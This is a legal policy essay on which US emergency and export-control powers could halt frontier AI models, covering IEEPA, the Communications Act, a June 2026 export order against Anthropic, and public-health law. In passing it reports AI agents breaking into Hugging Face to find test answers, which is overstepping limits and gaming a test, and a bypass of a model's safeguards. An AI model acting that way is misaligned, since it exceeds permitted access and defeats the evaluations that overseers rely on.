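On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. It was the Court's first ruling on tariffs under the Act. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and "large and persistent" trade deficits, then imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods, 10 per cent on most Chinese goods, and at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading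 partner.

The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 other words in IEEPA. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that regulating something does not ordinarily include taxing it, and that the government could not name any other statute in which "regulate" included taxing. IEEPA also lets the president "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. Justice Elena Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and transactions in the clause and found that none raised revenue, apart from the disputed combination of "regulate" and "importation".

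In the *Learning Resources* tariff case, no Supreme Court justice examined whether illegal drugs or trade deficits amounted to a real emergency. The government argued that courts could not review the emergency declarations, and the Court decided the case without settling whether they could. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* observes that all nine justices asked what Congress had authorised, because the government conceded that the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. Stronger evidence about fentanyl would therefore not have made the tariffs lawful.

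Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, also disagreed about how much control Congress keeps. Roberts thought that on the government's reading only a veto-proof majority could restrain the president. Kavanaugh replied that either house can refuse to fund the president's actions. That gives Congress leverage when the president needs money for troops or customs officers, but it would have less leverage over a halt order, which costs the government very little.

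### The major questions doctrine

Three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine. It requires an official who claims a power of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it.

The Court used the major questions doctrine in 2022 to stop a workplace-safety agency from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans, and in 2023 to stop the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans. In the loan case, the government relied on a statute that let the education secretary "waive or modify" rules in an emergency. It argued that courts should read emergency laws broadly because they exist to deal with unforeseen events, but the Court disagreed. Roberts rejected this argument again in *Learning Resources*, though only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan,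 Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to defeat the tariffs.

Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, accepted the doctrine but thought Congress had authorised the tariffs clearly enough to satisfy it. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress often gives presidents broad discretion on purpose. He thought it made little sense that a president could block all imports from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them.

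A halt order would avoid the problem that defeated the tariffs, because IEEPA does not mention taxes but does list "prohibit", "prevent" and "block". A developer challenging the order would instead have to argue that its training run was not the kind of foreign property or foreign threat that Congress had in mind.

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both used four clues to decide whether Congress had clearly granted a power. Courts are suspicious when a president finds a new power in an old law and when earlier presidents did not read the law that way. Both clues would count against a president who used IEEPA to stop AI research, since no president appears to have used it to stop an American company's research at home. The other two clues are whether the subject lies within the official's expertise and whether he is relying on obscure wording. These would favor the president, because national security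 is his field and the word "prohibit" in IEEPA is not obscure.

The division among the justices suggests that the government would have most difficulty when the danger was entirely domestic. Six accept some version of the major questions doctrine, and Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs would not help a president who halted an American laboratory because of what its own model might do. The government could try to avoid the doctrine by claiming that the president has some independent national-security authority. Gorsuch allowed that the doctrine may have less force where the president and Congress share a power. But without a statute authorising the halt, this claim would conflict with *Youngstown*.

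### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Congress included wartime powers over radio in the Communications Act of 1934. It added powers over wire facilities in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The two sets of powers are similar, but the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* gives them different triggers.

| | Radio stations | Wire facilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency; he may also act to preserve US neutrality | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
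| What else he must find | That he "deems it necessary" for national security or defence | The same |
| What he may do | Suspend or amend federal communications rules, close stations, or put them under government control | The same for wire facilities |
| How long the power lasts | No fixed limit | Until six months after the war or threat ends, or an earlier date set by Congress |

An ordinary national emergency gives the president only the radio powers in section 706. Data centres and AI services depend almost entirely on cables, so the president would generally need to proclaim a threat of war before using the section against them. Summaries sometimes merge these two triggers. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), for example, describes the whole section as applying in wartime or a national emergency.

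Even then, it is doubtful that a data centre is a facility for wire communication. The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by cable, together with the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". The cables and routers that carry questions to a model and bring back its answers fit that definition. The chips that compute the answers are harder to include, because their main function is calculation.

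A 2005 appeals court ruling supports this distinction. The Federal Communications Commission had required digital televisions to contain copy-protection technology, and the court held that its authority over transmission equipment did not extend to what that equipment did after receiving a broadcast. By the same reasoning, a chip is outside the Act while it is training a model. The government might answer that a data centre is a communications facility because thousands of chips exchange signals by cable throughout a training run, but that argument would also apply to nearly every large computer.

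Serving a model to customers involves sending text by cable, so it looks more like wire communication than training does. But the president could probably achieve more by closing the network connections than by trying to classify the model as wire communication. Cutting a data centre off from the internet would stop customers from using a model there, but would not stop a training run whose data and chips were already on site.

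The radio powers are an alternative that covers devices emitting electromagnetic waves at frequencies up to 100,000 megacycles, a range that includes the signals inside ordinary computers. But the president can close such a device only if it is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added that provision in 1951 to keep enemies from navigating by American transmitters. The president could also close a satellite link serving a data centre, but the centre could still communicate by cable.

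The government has sometimes read the radio powers broadly. In an early opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice reasoned that a president who could take over radio stations could also stop them from sending particular messages abroad. A modern government might make a similar argument for restricting an AI service instead of closing it. Courts would be more careful about that argument after *Learning Resources*, because the majority rejected the idea that a power to block imports includes the supposedly milder power to tax them. But the argument might survive, because restricting a service is much closer to closing it than a tariff is to an embargo.

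If the government took over a facility, it would have to pay just compensation. An owner who rejected the amount offered would receive 75 per cent of it and could sue for more. The section does not require payment if the president closes a facility without taking it over. A company that disobeyed would normally face a fine of no more than $5,000, but the people responsible could go to prison for up to a year.

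### The emergency powers in the three test cases

In the incident case, the government's best argument for using IEEPA would have come in the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Officials knew least then, and could reasonably have suspected foreign hackers, the target of the older emergency over foreign cyberattacks. OpenAI's discovery gave much stronger evidence of what had happened but removed the evidence of a foreign threat. Section 706 would not have helped either. Cutting OpenAI's connections would have interrupted the agents, which used the internet to reach Hugging Face, but the president would first have had to proclaim a threat of war.

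GPT-6 Astra fits IEEPA better. OpenAI's finding that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack skills would support a claim that the threat was unusual and extraordinary. If intelligence agencies also showed that hostile states or foreign criminal groups were seeking access, the threat would have a substantial foreign source. The president could then try to prohibit OpenAI from serving foreign customers, though OpenAI could invoke the exemption for informational materials. Blocking Astra's release to Americans would be much harder. To shut down the cables that carried the service, the president would again need a threat of war, perhaps because another state was preparing to use the model in an attack.

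A gradual trend like the one at Anthropic might qualify as the "unusual and extraordinary" threat that IEEPA requires. President Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits that he himself called persistent, and the Supreme Court did not say whether they qualified. President Biden's 2023 emergency over rival countries' progress in AI also concerned a trend. The greater obstacle is that Anthropic's research is accelerating inside the United States. Officials could cite the risk that a foreign government would steal the results, but they would need evidence that foreign hackers were trying to get in, because METR's finding that AI had sped up the research would not be evidence of that risk. Even evidence of hacking attempts would more readily justify an order to protect the research than an order to stop it.

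## The export-control order that took two AI models offline

Unlike IEEPA, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires neither a declared emergency nor a threat from abroad. It lets the Commerce Department decide when a company needs a licence to export goods, software or technology, or to share them with foreigners in the United States. In June 2026 the department used the Act against Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

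### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, testers from the American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards.

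At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

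The department relaxed the order two weeks later, after intensive talks. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could give Mythos to "certain trusted partners". The organisations on a list attached to the letter no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's, according to Reddie (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

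### How the department could act so quickly

Commerce usually controls an exported item by putting it on a public list, where every company can see which destinations require a licence. A Biden administration rule would have listed the weights of the most powerful AI models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Fable and Mythos were therefore not on the list, and adding them would have taken time.

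The department instead used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. In August 2022 the bureau used such a letter to tell the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and general rules followed in October. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the letters usually concern dealings with particular customers who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

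Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, revealing that he had cited two legal authorities. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which restricts exports for use by military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under that section, the bureau can send an "is informed" letter if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use an item for that purpose or divert it to such a service.

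"Unacceptable risk" is a discretionary standard that an official must judge, and section 744.22 does not say how much evidence the official needs. The section's subject is fairly narrow, but Lutnick's order was much wider and also required a Canadian engineer or a French hospital to get a licence. The Harvard Law Review essay on the case calls the citation of this section odd and points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible.

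The other authority was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, and the Act gives the example of informing a person that an export needs a licence, which is what Lutnick did. But the provision applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. The bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, later testified that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Government lawyers could argue that interim controls are useful only if Commerce can impose them before that slow process finishes. A challenger would reply that the interim power covers only technology that has already been through it.

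Congress also made it hard to challenge these decisions in court. A company hurt by an agency's order can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and a judge can cancel the order if it is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's export-control work from that law, including its rules on public consultation and judicial review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

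Courts seldom accept the claim that an agency went plainly beyond its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer argued that Commerce had no authority to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company would probably lose, because it was unlikely to show, as it had to, that the department had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The public-comment requirement for emerging technology might be such a limit, and a judge could rule on that more easily than on whether the models were dangerous.

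### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even a valid "is informed" letter can require a licence only for an export. The regulations define an export as sending or taking an item out of the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases technology or source code to a foreigner. Lutnick relied on both definitions.

The definitions fit a model's weights well. If Anthropic emailed the weights to Paris, or gave a copy to a foreign employee in San Francisco, it would probably be exporting technology. But customers who use Fable never receive the weights. They send prompts to Anthropic's computers, which run the model and send back text.

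Cloud computing is the closest precedent. A foreign company can rent an American firm's computers and run programs on them without receiving the machines or their designs, and the bureau has treated this as a service outside the export regulations. In a 2016 rule, it explained that a release must reveal the underlying technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring foreign remote access under export controls. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not cover such access.

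The rules on software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run but people can hardly read. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but providing object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct much of a program from it. The Harvard essay argues that if the chance of reconstruction does not make providing object code a release, it should not make providing access to a model a release either.

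The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that a company which lets foreigners question a model freely also lets them take the technology, even if the weights never leave its servers.

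This reply is stronger than the comparison with object code suggests. An engineer who reconstructs a program still has to understand and rebuild it, whereas distillation produces a working model directly. But distillation requires an enormous number of questions. The risk is a much better reason to limit bulk use, or customers linked to rival laboratories, than to cut off a foreign student who asks for help with an essay.

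Rozenshtein suggests another way to defend the order. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If a foreign user got instructions for building such software from Fable, the answer might itself be an export. This argument avoids the dispute over release, because the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not name any controlled items that their answers would help to build. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers.

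Anthropic might also have invoked an exemption for software already widely disseminated. The Harvard essay describes this argument as plausible, but the exemption seems a poor fit for a company that keeps its models' weights secret and sells access on its own terms.

### What officials had and what Anthropic saw

The government did not publish its evidence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest defence of the order. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the administration imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks compared what the bypass made possible to an operable cyber weapon.

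According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

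Anthropic described much weaker evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company wrote that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said officials had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had also seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It judged the flaws the report described to be minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too.

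On 30 June Anthropic identified the report as the work of Amazon researchers and added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It had nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic did not address Sacks's claim that it had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model before the order.

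According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the testing centre that Kessler named thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But CAISI's opinion is known only from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

The Amazon report was at least credible evidence that someone could get past one of Fable's safeguards, but it showed nothing about foreign military intelligence. Section 744.22 would best fit the allegation that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that this allegation had a single source, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it.

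The two sides were applying different tests, so better evidence would not have settled the whole dispute. Anthropic argued about incremental risk, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Under that test, withdrawing Fable protects nobody if cheaper models can find the same flaws. Hoefer describes the alternative, a capability-based test, under which a model that can do something dangerous may need controls even if other models can do it too.

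Hoefer takes the capability-based test seriously because a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread, and it may spread before officials can prove that a model is uniquely dangerous. The test is also easier to apply, since officials do not have to know what every other model can do. But almost every frontier model has some skill that an official could call sensitive. Anthropic claimed that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

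The law did not require the department to choose between these tests. It also did not require Lutnick to show that an attack was likely, that Fable was more dangerous than its competitors, or that a narrower order would have failed. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Officials could cite these scores, but the companies would be designing the measure the government used to judge them.

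### The challenge in Congress and in court

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what he had based the order on. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions. They asked which "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, what facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when the public could use Fable again. They requested answers by 26 June.

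At the July hearing, Kessler explained that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone. Some critics also suspected that the government was acting on a grudge, since the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies.

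On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It said that it had lost the most important tool in its product development overnight. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic, by contrast, thanked the administration for working quickly towards a solution.

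In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company claims that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. The government lifted the order a week later, and no ruling on its legality appears to have followed.

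The government could now ask the judge to dismiss the case because there is no order left to cancel. Legion would cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which a man sued over his place on the government's No Fly List and the FBI then removed him from it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that his removal did not end the case, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list. Kessler's testimony would help Legion. When asked what would happen if the next developer did not cooperate, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

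### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Kessler meant companies that bypassed the voluntary review process President Trump had created ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could show the government their models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to lead the work.

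Under the order, a developer can submit a model for evaluation. The NSA's director then uses classified tests of the model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", so the trigger for review is a measurable threshold that the public cannot see. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days and that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners.

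The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or government approval before release, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) points out. A developer can therefore legally ignore the process. But the Commerce Department kept its existing power to send an "is informed" letter, and Kessler suggested that a company that ignored the process might receive one.

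The White House announced in early August that the framework was ready. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for its publication. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large AI companies had read the framework by then, but most open-source developers had not.

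The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. He asked which models it covered and whether a participating developer could still share its models with foreign governments. The label is fair in that a company has to weigh a 30-day review against the risk of losing a product overnight. In one respect, though, the framework protects companies less than ordinary licensing, in which an applicant can usually read the criteria and receives a decision. A developer that completes this review has no public assurance that Commerce will not act against its model.

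The administration's later announcements have mostly concerned a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. The signatories promise internal controls and outside audits, but the accord gives the government no new power to block a release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and set deadlines for carrying out the accord, including the end of the year for hiring outside auditors. The article does not mention the June framework.

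### A halt order by accident

The June order stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have complied by blocking only foreign users. If companies introduce such checks, export controls will become much less useful for taking a model offline.

Of the three test cases, a similar letter would have the most effect on GPT-6 Astra. Commerce could cite OpenAI's own finding that the model had Critical cyber abilities, and OpenAI would have to exclude its foreign users or, if it could not identify them, withdraw the model. The models in the other two cases, the Hugging Face break-in and the research at Anthropic, were unreleased, so there were no foreign customers to cut off. A letter about those models would have a firmer legal basis because it would concern foreign employees with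 access to the weights themselves. But American staff could keep training and using the models, and Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

The Commerce Department's order was the first federal order to take deployed frontier models offline. The department did not show publicly that any foreign intelligence service was likely to use the two models. The rule it cited required only that officials see an "unacceptable risk", and Congress had exempted their judgement from the ordinary review in which a court could examine their evidence.

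## Public-health emergency powers and their limits

American officials relied mostly on state law when they closed restaurants, shops and churches in 2020 to slow COVID-19. The two main federal powers, both in the Public Health Service Act, are narrower. Section 319 lets the health secretary declare an emergency, and section 361 lets the federal government make rules to stop diseases from spreading. All these powers let officials act on what scientists expect to happen, and the lawsuits over them show how much evidence judges require.

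### A declaration that closes nothing

To declare an emergency under section 319 (*Public health emergencies* in the U.S. Code), the secretary must determine that a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or that such an emergency "otherwise exists", for instance because of a bioterrorist attack. The secretary must first consult public health officials "as may be necessary". The section does not define a public health emergency or set a standard of evidence. A declaration lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it repeatedly on the same facts. The COVID-19 declaration lasted from January 2020 to May 2023. The secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours of a declaration but does not need its approval.

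A public-health emergency declaration mostly releases money and relaxes rules. ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a guide from the health department's emergency-preparedness office, lists the secretary's powers under a declaration, which include drawing on emergency funds, hiring temporary staff, and waiving some requirements of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. The list does not include closing a business, which requires another law. The statute does allow "such action as may be appropriate", but its examples are grants, contracts and investigations, and ASPR adds that any action must be consistent with the secretary's other legal powers.

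The Secretary of Health and Human Services can use the Public Health Emergency Fund before an emergency begins, on finding a "significant potential" for one. This is a looser standard than the one for declaring an emergency. An AI law could similarly let the government fund testing and preparation on weak evidence without letting it restrict anyone on that basis.

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act (42 U.S.C. § 264) lets the government make rules, including restrictions on people, that it judges "necessary" to prevent communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exercises this power. The section lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of contaminated animals or articles, then adds "other measures".

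Section 361 requires more specific evidence for more intrusive measures. To make a general rule, the official need only judge it necessary. Before destroying an article, officials must find that it is contaminated enough to be a source of dangerous infection. They can detain people only for diseases that the president has listed, such as plague, smallpox and new strains of influenza that could cause a pandemic. To examine someone inside the country, they must reasonably believe that the person is infected and could carry the disease across state lines. They can detain that person further only if the examination confirms the infection.

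### From smallpox to church attendance

The leading early case on health emergencies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Massachusetts let a local board of health require vaccination whenever the board considered it necessary for public health or safety. In February 1902 the Cambridge board ordered residents to be vaccinated against smallpox, stating that the disease was present in the city and increasing. Henning Jacobson refused and was fined five dollars.

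At Jacobson's trial, the only evidence of the danger was the vaccination order itself. The prosecution gave no case counts, and the judge excluded all the evidence Jacobson offered, most of which concerned whether vaccines were safe and effective. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jacobson had refused vaccination, but it did not have to prove separately that smallpox was spreading.

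The Supreme Court upheld Jacobson's conviction by seven votes to two (FindLaw, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, 2024). Thin evidence was enough because Jacobson had not disputed that smallpox was increasing, and most doctors and most of the public believed in vaccination. The Court said that judges should strike down a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violated the Constitution. It said they could also step in if officials applied a valid law arbitrarily or went far beyond what safety required.

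A government defending a halt order would cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), which upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination, but the case would give it limited help. Jacobson did not dispute the danger of smallpox, whereas a frontier developer would dispute that its work is dangerous. Vaccination had also been in use for a century by 1905, and no measure against AI risk has a comparable record.

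In November 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court was much more demanding. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, it voted five to four to block New York Governor Andrew Cuomo's limits on attendance at religious services while the lawsuit continued. The limits were 10 people in "red" zones, where COVID-19 was spreading fastest, and 25 in the surrounding "orange" zones.

New York had strong evidence about the epidemic. At least 26,000 people had died in the state, and new cases had risen from about 700 a day at the end of the summer to more than 4,800. Medical experts had explained that services were risky because people sit close together indoors for a long time, talking and singing. But the churches and synagogues that sued had operated for months without an outbreak, and the state did not claim that anyone had caught the virus at their services. The state also had not shown that milder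 rules would fail. It could have tied attendance limits to the size of the building, since some of the churches could seat more than 1,000 people.

The majority was also troubled that, in a red zone, New York let a large shop admit hundreds of customers and set no limit for acupuncturists. Because the state treated worship more harshly than these businesses, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The dissenting justices rejected this comparison. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared services with concerts and films, which New York had banned completely, and thought they were obviously unlike a bicycle shop, where people do not gather to sing for an hour.

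A developer would face a similar dispute over which models its own should be compared with. Anthropic has already argued that other public models could do what worried officials about Fable. But New York had to meet strict scrutiny only because the case concerned religion. A developer would get the same protection if a court accepted that the First Amendment covers training or running a model, and courts have not settled that question. Otherwise the government would probably need only a reasonable basis for its order, and could restrict one dangerous model before dealing with the rest.

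Courts may also defer less to officials as an emergency goes on. In May 2020 Chief Justice John Roberts voted to leave California's limits on worship in place, partly because so much about the virus was uncertain. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself in the New York case, thought this reason for deference no longer held by November. By his reasoning, a government that halted a model on thin evidence would need better evidence to keep it offline for months.

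### The ban on evictions

The CDC's ban on evicting tenants was based on more evidence than the Cambridge board offered, but it still failed. Congress had paused many evictions early in the pandemic, but the pause expired in July 2020. In September the CDC used section 361 to impose a wider ban, which it extended several times. The ban ended on 31 July 2021, and three days later the CDC brought it back for counties where the virus was spreading quickly.

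The CDC argued that evicted tenants would crowd into shelters or relatives' homes and spread the virus. It cited models in which eviction raised the risk of infection by up to 30 per cent for some tenants and the people they moved in with. It also cited studies that traced more than 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths to the end of state eviction bans. By late August the country had about 150,000 new cases a day, and more than 90 per cent of counties met the conditions for the CDC's ban.

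In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), six U.S. Supreme Court justices accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting the virus, but allowed a lower court's judgment against the federal eviction ban to take effect. They interpreted "other measures" in section 361 of the Public Health Service Act in light of the examples listed there, which all identify, isolate or destroy the disease itself. Evictions affect the spread of disease between states only indirectly, through tenants who move to another state while infected.

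The majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, since the eviction ban covered at least 80 per cent of the country. The justices asked whether the government's reading would also let the CDC order companies to provide free computers so that people could work from home. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that section 361 undoubtedly allows quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than a limit on evictions does. His argument is reasonable, but it would be harder to make for an order halting AI development, because the link to disease would be less clear than it is for quarantine.

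### Using a general emergency law against a developer

State governments start with broader powers than the federal government because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. Many states let the governor use it in an emergency. California matters most for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

California's Emergency Services Act allows the governor to proclaim a state of emergency when there are "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril to the safety of persons and property". The definition, in the California Legislature's *CA SB468*, lists examples including fire, flood, epidemic and riot. Lawmakers added cyberterrorism with *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) and electromagnetic pulse attacks a few years later. The list does not mention AI, but it ends with "other conditions". The emergency must also be, or be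 likely to become, too large for any single city or county to control.

Once the governor proclaims an emergency, section 8627 of the California Emergency Services Act gives him "all police power vested in the state" in the affected area, to the extent he deems necessary. Governor Gavin Newsom used the Act in 2020 to close every business he considered non-essential, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Ghost Golf v. Newson Petition for Review*, filed for a miniature-golf business that had to close. The emergency ends when the governor or the legislature declares it over.

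California's courts have accepted this arrangement. In *Newsom v. Superior Court*, the California Court of Appeal (2021) held that the Emergency Services Act lets a governor issue orders that work like new laws. SCOCAblog's *It's time to amend the Emergency Services Act* calls this the first appellate ruling on section 8627. The case concerned an order to mail ballots to all voters, and the state's Supreme Court declined to review it (Horvitz & Levy, 2021). A second appeal court followed the ruling when it rejected the miniature-golf company's challenge, according to Justia's *Ghost Golf, Inc. v. Newsom*. The danger in both cases plainly met the definition, so the rulings give little indication of how a court would treat a less familiar one.

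The hardest part of justifying an order against a developer would be showing "extreme peril" within California. The break-in at Hugging Face probably doesn't meet that standard, because the agents obtained little private data and the danger was already passing when OpenAI disclosed its role. "Cyberterrorism" would also be a poor description of the incident, since the agents were looking for the answers to a test.

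GPT-6 Astra would give a governor a better case for declaring an emergency. The governor could cite OpenAI's own finding that the model can attack well-protected critical systems, and argue that California's power grid and hospitals have been in peril since OpenAI released it. OpenAI would answer that safeguards restrict this capability, so it does not yet create a condition of peril.

The Act also lists the governor's warning of an earthquake prediction as an example, which both sides could use. It shows that the legislature was willing to treat a forecast as an emergency, but a developer would point out that lawmakers expressly named that kind of forecast. The acceleration of research at Anthropic would be the weakest of the three grounds because it is not tied to any particular harm to people or property in the state.

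A governor who won these arguments would still have limited reach. He could give orders to company staff in San Francisco, but many of the data centres are in other states, and the developer would argue that he was regulating business beyond California's borders. A power written for AI, such as the one proposed in California in 2026, would at least remove doubt about what counts as peril.

### If someone used AI to make a pathogen

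All these powers would apply to an outbreak that began with an AI model's advice, because none of them depends on where a disease comes from. The health secretary could declare an emergency under section 319, which expressly covers bioterrorist attacks. Under section 361, the CDC could quarantine infected people and destroy contaminated laboratory samples. If the disease was not on the president's list, the president would have to add it before anyone could detain patients.

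Using section 361 against the developer would be much harder. An AI model cannot be infected or contaminated, so an order to switch it off would depend on "other measures". The government would argue that stopping the model from giving out instructions for making a pathogen prevents the "introduction" of a disease. The developer would cite the eviction case and describe a similar chain of events, in which some users ask for instructions, a few succeed in making the pathogen, and one releases it.

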